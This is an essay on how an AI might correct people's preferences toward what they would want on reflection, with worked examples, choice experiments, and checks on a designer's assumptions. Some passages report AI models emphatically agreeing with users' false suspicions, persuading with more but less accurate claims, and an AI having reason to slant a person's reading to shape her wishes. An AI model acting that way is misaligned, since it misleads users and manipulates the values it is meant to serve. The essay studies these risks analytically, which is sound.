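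Here is a simple model of how this could happen to Ruth. Let $e$, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to her father's enjoyment, and $1 - e$ the weight she gives to his health. Suppose $e$ starts at 0.5, reading a book about diet halves it, and a long talk with her father moves it halfway from its current value to 1.

$$\text{book, then talk: } 0.5 \to 0.25 \to 0.625 \qquad \text{talk, then book: } 0.5 \to 0.75 \to 0.375$$

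She has the same two experiences in both cases, but ends up caring more about his enjoyment in one and more about his health in the other. More reflection won't fix this, because if she keeps alternating between books and talks, $e$ eventually swings between about one third after each book and two thirds after each talk, and the answer depends on when she stops. If she instead averaged everything she had read and heard, the order wouldn't matter. Whether reflection converges therefore depends on how people respond to experience, which is an empirical question.

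Carlsmith points out that partial agreement among a person's possible idealized selves may be enough. His own may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that this would be a mistake. Similarly, if Ruth's father finds the fatty salad dull, the Ruth who cares about his health and the Ruth who cares about his enjoyment would both rather order him soup. An AI can act on that without knowing which of them she would become. It can't use the same argument to choose between soup and a rich pasta dish he loves, because the two Ruths would disagree.

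Even complete agreement might not bind the person. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can refuse to follow that self. On the view he finds most attractive, idealized selves are advisors, and deciding which to trust is partly a way of creating one's values. This view suits an AI that can describe to Nora several ways she might come to live without ghosts and let her decide, but it is less useful when the AI has to act before she has made up her mind.

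### What people do when they see conflicts in their own choices

Economists have studied reflection on a small scale. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice regard this as an error. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and first offered them a set of rules that could make choices between lotteries for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get A over C. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which in this case would give the person C instead of A.

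About 85% of participants accepted a typical standard rule, while only around 10% accepted a typical reversed one. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Participants then saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Real money depended on their decisions at every stage.

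| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unresolved | 37% | 33% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

The contrast between the columns suggests that people weren't simply obeying whatever rule they had agreed to. But the averages combine very different results for different rules. Participants changed their lottery choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which one a person prefers. In an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with it, and to fit its opposite in 31% of conflicts with that.

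*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the data so that people with many conflicts, or rules with many questions, would not dominate the results. People revised significantly more toward the standard rule than toward its opposite for only two of the six rules: transitivity and the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", under which someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick it from A and B. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects.

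The missing effects for the other four rules don't show that people reject them. One of these rules only requires a person to make the same choice twice. Participants changed their choices in 79% of 52 conflicts with it, but there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule for comparison. For the rules about mixing lotteries, Bayle and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood how their choices broke the rules. Fatigue could also explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version that charged people $1 to make the choice themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last.

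Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a longer procedure. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary retirement investments, often presenting the same choice in different ways. One screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another the same chances in a single stage. When a student's answers to the same choice differed, the researchers showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. When a student's preferences were circular, like Francene's, they asked the student to rank the options, though the student could decline. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

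In that group, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs they saw. When the researchers asked the same questions about pairs that were already consistent, the students revised only 1.9%, so the invitation to reconsider didn't by itself make them change their answers. Some students still chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and this inconsistency was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). They may have thought the earlier refusal was a good reason to choose differently.

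The students said that they had made a mistake at first in 45.7% of the revisions, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in another 38.4%. Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for the revised choice, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. But the second explanation also fits Carlsmith's suspicion that reflection partly creates the values it seems to uncover. If so, different questions might have created different values.

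Some evidence suggests that the students were moving toward stable preferences. Their choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time before reconsideration and 72.2% afterwards. Most of them faced different amounts of money the second time. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered choices still differed from the ones they had made a few weeks earlier. Some of the inconsistency also returned between the sessions.

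These results support Christiano's small steps better than they support a forecast of Nora's outlook after years of thought. They show that people often welcome removing a conflict once they see it, and that they can tell a sensible rule from an absurd one. But everyone in these studies was choosing between amounts of money, where more is plainly better. Nobody had to give up a concept or decide whether a loyalty was worth keeping. The researchers also chose which conflicts to show. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching", since participants learn about a rule and then see where they have broken it. And neither study tested convergence, which would require giving people the same material in different orders and checking whether their final views differed.

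The students at Cornell declined to rank the options in 160 of 591 circular sets, most often because they didn't know what they preferred. An idealization procedure that always produces a complete ranking would have to supply an answer that these students didn't have when asked directly.

### Reasons behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences aren't the basis of human values. People construct preferences from reasons and from evaluative concepts such as "healthy" or "kind", and may hold values that they can't measure on a single scale. On this view, a person can be rational without having a complete and consistent ranking of everything, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

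This changes what a designer should look for when a person reflects. Suppose Ruth prefers soup to pasta for her father because of his heart. An AI that stores only this ranking can check whether it is consistent with her other rankings. If the AI also stores the reason, it can tell that the preference should weaken when a doctor says his heart is fine. It can also tell whether Ruth has found a better reason or has just grown tired of the question. The egoist novel is still a hard case, because its readers may have reasons too.

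Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than match a person's preferences, actual or idealized. Other systems should meet the standards of their own roles, and everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. They offer these ideas as a research program, not a finished theory. One advantage is that nobody needs to compute what Ruth would think after a year. But people negotiating the role of an assistant would still have to decide what a good one does when Ruth asks for a light dinner and means the salad. They would have to choose between her actual model, a corrected one and one she would endorse after reflection, though they would at least make that choice openly.

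The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 accepts the kinds of reliance on an AI that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask for much less idealization. They tell the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

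Anthropic's example is easy because almost any reasonable way of reflecting gives the same answer, unless the person has said they want to learn to program. Ruth's reliance on an AI to choose her father's dinners could be harder. Depending on how a year of reflection went, she might be grateful for the time it had saved her or sorry that she no longer knew what he liked to eat.

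## Checking a correction for the designer's choices

An idealization procedure produces an answer even if its designer chose the steps badly. Suppose an AI tells Edith that she would want a filter on her well if she knew more about the water. This may be true of Edith, or it may only follow from how the designer defined "pure" and which laboratory they trusted. Someone judging the recommendation, such as Edith's daughter or an outside auditor, can check by changing the designer's choices and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

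### Varying the choices

The judge starts by listing the designer's choices: which of Edith's errors to correct, which sources would supply the facts and in what order, which of her concepts could change, and when to stop. In this case the designer corrected her beliefs about both untouched and treated water, set her starting probability of germs at 1%, trusted one laboratory's report completely, and stopped there. The designer also took "pure" to mean that nothing has been added, and gave purity 3 points for its own sake. With those settings, the AI recommends the filter.

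The judge then changes each setting while holding the others fixed. When a setting is a number, finding the value at which the recommendation changes is more useful than trying a single alternative.

| Choice | Designer's setting | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of germs | 1% | Filter stays best above about 0.25% |
| Chance that the laboratory reports germs whatever is in the water | 0 | Filter stays best below about 0.3% |
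| Points for purity itself | 3 | Filter stays best above about 1.8 |
| Meaning of "pure" | Nothing added | "No germs" leads to chlorination |
| Errors corrected | Untouched and treated water | Correcting only chlorinated water leaves the well alone |
| When to stop | After one report | A second laboratory's agreement changes nothing |

The order of the reports has no effect, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever comes first. Order can matter when a real person learns, as it did for Ruth with her book about diet and the talk with her father.

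The weak point of the correction is the assumption that the laboratory is reliable. If Edith sees even one chance in 300 that it finds germs in everybody's water, updating from her own prior would lead her to leave the well alone. The designer may have good reasons to trust the laboratory more than that, but the recommendation then depends on the designer's trust rather than Edith's.

Changing one setting at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. Suppose Edith again gives the laboratory a 5% chance of always reporting germs, so that one report isn't enough to make her want the filter. A report from a second, independent laboratory that she distrusts equally would raise her probability of germs to about 80%, and then she would want it. Another report from the first laboratory would add almost nothing, because a laboratory that always reports germs would do so again. The choice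 of when to stop therefore matters for someone who distrusts laboratories, although it made no difference in the table. Six choices with two settings each give only 64 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

The judge now knows to ask Edith whether she minds additives for their own sake, because her answer decides between the filter and chlorine. Given the true risks, filtering would leave her 2 points worse off than chlorinating if she cares only about health, while chlorinating would leave her 1 point worse off than filtering if she values purity. An AI that thought the two equally likely and had to guess would therefore do best to chlorinate. But it would then be putting a chemical in her drinking water with an even chance that she minds, so it should ask her first.

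The list will probably be incomplete, because designers make some choices without noticing them. A second designer could build the correction independently and compare the results. But if both begin with the same three options, neither will notice that Edith could boil her water.

### What voters would want if they knew more

Political scientists have corrected people's opinions on a large scale without speaking to them. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had all been well informed. Scott Althaus applied the same approach to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). The method is often called simulated informed opinion.

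It begins with a survey that records each person's vote, their traits $x$, such as age, income and religion, and a measure $k$ of how much they know about politics, from 0 to 1. The researcher then fits an equation of roughly this form:

$$\Pr(\text{vote for a candidate}) = F\big(a + b \cdot x + k\,(c + d \cdot x)\big).$$

The function $F$ turns any number into a probability. The terms multiplied by $k$ let knowledge change both how people vote and how much each trait affects their vote, so learning more can move rich and poor voters in opposite directions. After fitting the equation to the real votes, the researcher sets $k$ to 1 for everyone, keeps their traits the same and recalculates the probabilities. In effect, this assigns each person the opinion of a well-informed person with similar traits.

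Bartels found that this changed the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate by about 10 percentage points. Many of the changes canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better.

An invented example shows how much such results can depend on the list of traits. A village votes on whether to chlorinate its shared well. Half the villagers are parents.

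| Group | Share who know little about water | Support among those who know little | Support among those who know a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Others | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Actual support is 50.5%. If everyone is given the opinion of the well-informed people in their group, support rises to 65%. But suppose some parents read up on water because their child had fallen ill, and the illness also made them favor chlorine. Suppose also that 75% of parents whose child had been ill support it and 35% of other parents do, regardless of how much they know. A researcher who adds illness to the list of traits then gets 53%, so the correction shrinks from 14.5 points to 2.5 even though nobody's answers have changed.

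Real surveys can have the same problem. People who know a lot about politics tend to be more interested in it, and age and income don't capture that interest. Researchers also choose how to measure knowledge. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how well informed people seemed, while Althaus relied largely on factual questions. Interviewers may rate confident people too highly, and a quiz about who holds which office may be a poor test of whether someone understands water treatment. A judge should therefore rerun the estimate with other measures and other traits, and treat it as a fact about the voters only if it stays roughly the same.

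Even a stable estimate depends on the assumption that an uninformed person would come to agree with informed people who resemble her. The light bulb experiment didn't need this assumption because Allcott and Taubinsky gave people the facts and let them choose again. In a simulation, the villagers never hear the facts or get a chance to object.

### Asking whether the person accepts the result

Once the judge has varied the choices, the AI can show the person the recommendation and the steps that led to it, and ask about each. Edith may accept the filter but object that the AI reached it by treating her dislike of chlorine as superstition. The AI should then correct that step, or it will probably make a similar mistake the next time she cares about an additive. Or she may accept every step and still not want the filter, perhaps because the model leaves out something she cares about, such as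 the taste, or because she hasn't taken in what the steps imply.

Edith can object only to what she notices. Stuart Armstrong has suggested that every truly terrible outcome can be described in a way that would make a person reject it. If so, a second AI could look for objections on Edith's behalf and put them to her. But a commenter on Demski's essay thinks it quite possible that people would find some important flaws only after long philosophical reflection, and that no practical check would reveal them sooner.

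Her acceptance is also weak evidence if the process would have produced it whether or not the correction was right, as with the novel that turns its readers into egoists. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* raises the same doubt with a pleasure machine. Everyone who spends time in the machine comes to regard doing so as the highest good, so their agreement doesn't show whether they have discovered something valuable or become addicted.

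A person's acceptance of a correction is weak evidence that the correction is good if people would accept most bad ones too. Suppose that a correction is equally likely to be good or bad, and that people accept 90% of good ones. If they also accept 85% of bad ones, acceptance raises the probability that the correction is good from 50% to only 51%. If they accept just 20% of bad ones, it raises the probability to 82%.

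Some evidence from real conversations suggests that people often approve of bad changes to their beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

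Only about 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In these conversations, Claude seldom invented false information and more often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, for instance that colleagues were secretly watching them. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

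Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs rated them more positively than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote for them, gave far lower ratings. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers identified such actions largely by looking for expressions of regret. Still, it makes sense that people can regret a message once they see its effects, while a person who doesn't realize a new belief is false has no reason to complain.

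People chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more accurate reply. So the study can't show that false beliefs caused the approval. It does suggest that a designer who checks corrections by asking satisfied users will miss many factual mistakes.

### Information that persuades

A designer who wants to correct Ruth's factual errors will naturally tell the AI to give her plenty of facts and evidence. The same instruction makes an AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned left-wing or right-wing position on a political issue. The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals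 to the person's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most effective, changing people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

That strategy also made the models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting for persuasive replies also reduced accuracy, but by less. For some open models, Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one that a trained model predicted would persuade best. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

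The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that a model made to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. So a designer could mislead Ruth while sincerely trying to inform her.

Ruth can't be expected to filter out the mistakes either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI beat even elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Of the people who began by opposing the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

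Participants could barely tell when their partner was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had "lied or made things up." Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. So if Edith reports that a conversation taught her a lot about germs, the judge still has to check what the AI told her.

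The amount of information the AI gave seems to explain much of its advantage. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A designer could limit a correction in a similar way, which would give Ruth more time to think about each fact and leave fewer facts for someone to check. The AI could still choose the facts that favor one conclusion.

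These AIs had a position to defend, so the experiments don't show that an AI with no position would steer people as much. The effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. A judge who asks for acceptance at the end of a conversation is therefore probably asking when the AI's influence is strongest. Asking again months later would help, but a change that fades isn't necessarily a mistake, because people also forget true facts, as many of the light bulb buyers did.

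### What to ask beforehand

Some questions are worth asking before the correction changes the person's mind. Ruth can say which sources she trusts about food, who should argue the other side, and whether the AI may argue for a conclusion or only answer her questions. She can also say what would make her think the process had gone wrong. She might answer, "If I stop caring whether Dad enjoys his dinner, something has happened to me." If she does stop caring after a year of reading, the designer shouldn't treat her contentment as proof that the process went well.

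Her earlier answer shouldn't settle it automatically either. Nora, for example, might have ruled out every source that could show her she was wrong about ghosts. When the earlier and later answers conflict, the designer can pause the correction and check which step caused the change. The change is easier to trust if it came from a fact Ruth had agreed in advance would matter, such as a warning from her father's doctor, than if it came from the tenth article in a row on the dangers of fat.

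Another check is to have the AI argue for a filter to one group of villagers and for chlorine to another, with the same number of claims and the same amount of time. If 80% of each group agrees with the case it heard, that mainly reflects the AI's skill at arguing. If 80% accept the filter and 15% accept chlorine, the result is better evidence of what the villagers care about. The test has to use people who resemble Edith, because hearing one case would affect how she responds to the other.

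### Models that track what the person cares about

Even with these checks, the designer still controls the correction. Other proposals try to give the person that control, such as Demski's idea of using models that track what she cares about by her own standards.

The woman who wants to be free of depression would have to believe that the AI's estimates track how depressed she really is. The designer shouldn't train the AI to match her own estimates, because the AI could then succeed by changing her opinion of how she feels. She can judge the AI partly by its behavior and partly by checking its design, or having someone she trusts check it, for signs that the AI is trying to fool her.

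The weakness is that her confidence in the AI is one more belief that a persuasive AI could produce. A record of correct predictions would give her better grounds for that confidence. If the AI correctly predicts which nights she will sleep badly, she has some reason to trust it about her sleep, but much less reason to trust it about whether she would be satisfied with sleeping better while her mood stayed the same, because no prediction she can check would settle that.

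One reader of Demski's work proposed a practical compromise in which the AI would combine the person's values with its own beliefs, but ask her whenever the result differed too much from what she would approve. In Edith's own model, filtering the water scores 2 points below leaving it alone. The AI will consult her before installing the filter if its threshold for asking is 1 point, but not if it is 3. The threshold therefore belongs on the judge's list of the designer's choices.

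Demski also warns that whenever a process of reflection sets an AI's goal, the AI has a reason to influence that process. If it must do whatever Ruth would endorse after a year of reading, and it picks the books, it may pick ones that leave her with wishes that are easy to satisfy. A possible remedy, which a comment on his essay credits to Armstrong, is to have the AI plan as if it couldn't affect Ruth in manipulative ways. It would then calculate no benefit from slanting the reading list. But somebody has to specify which influences are manipulative, and the commenter doesn't know how.

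### Staying close to present preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function. It starts with the comparisons people already make in their own mental models. Ruth might picture her father climbing the stairs easily, then picture him out of breath, and prefer the first. Comparisons like this cover only a few features of the world and may conflict. The AI would combine them, using Ruth's preferences about her own preferences to help decide how much each one counts.

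The agenda limits how far this process may take her from where she began. One way to do this is to ask only short hypothetical questions that she can answer more or less as she is, such as "Would you rather he lost five kilos or enjoyed his dinners?" A month of questions, each building on the last, could change her as much as the year of reading would, and the AI would choose the questions.

The limit protects Ruth from a persuasive AI, but it also restricts what she can learn. Nora may need to move a long way from her present views before she can say anything useful about a world without ghosts. The designer has to decide how far a person's views may move. The designer also has to decide how to weigh Ruth's picture of the stairs against her picture of a happy dinner when she has no view on how to weigh them. Some designers would go by how strong each feeling is and others by how often it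 comes up, and the AI could recommend a different dinner depending on the method.

### Letting people judge which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let a group of people map out which changes in values count as learning. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to her for more than practical reasons. If Ruth is choosing a restaurant for dinner with her father, whether it is open doesn't count, but whether it is quiet enough for them to talk might.

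One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else. For example, Ruth might move from "choose what keeps his weight down" to "choose what lets him stay well and still look forward to dinner". If she then no longer needs the old value, the new one is wiser for her.

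To collect these judgments, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each person about what the chatbot should attend to in its answer, and wrote the result on a card the person could edit. Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

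The result was a moral graph, in which an arrow from one value to another meant a majority judged the second wiser in a given context. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, where the judgments were circular. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well. When they saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair.

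Participants had more control than most proposals give people. They described their values in their own words, and anyone can trace a value in the graph back to the people who gave it. But they judged changes in fictional characters, and Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and that nobody yet knows by how much. This gap is serious because AI is good at persuading people. The reversal test would suit this case. GPT-4 could write an equally good story in which the character moves the other way, and different participants could judge it.

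The high approval figures also come from people who had just been through the process. The graph records what most participants thought, so it could rank Ruth's father's autonomy above his health even if she disagrees. If an AI followed the graph anyway, other people's views would determine her correction.

The ranking rule also matters. The researchers picked the best value for each context using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. When a value is judged wiser than another, it gains more if the other is highly ranked. On the abortion question, the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often was "Informed Autonomy", roughly helping someone make her own well-informed decision. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes. They take the rise as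 a sign that PageRank brings out expertise. That may be right, but the same answers gave different results under the two rules. Anyone who doubts the ranking can recalculate it from the recorded judgments, but checking whether a different interviewer would have drawn out different values would require going back to the 500 participants or finding new ones.
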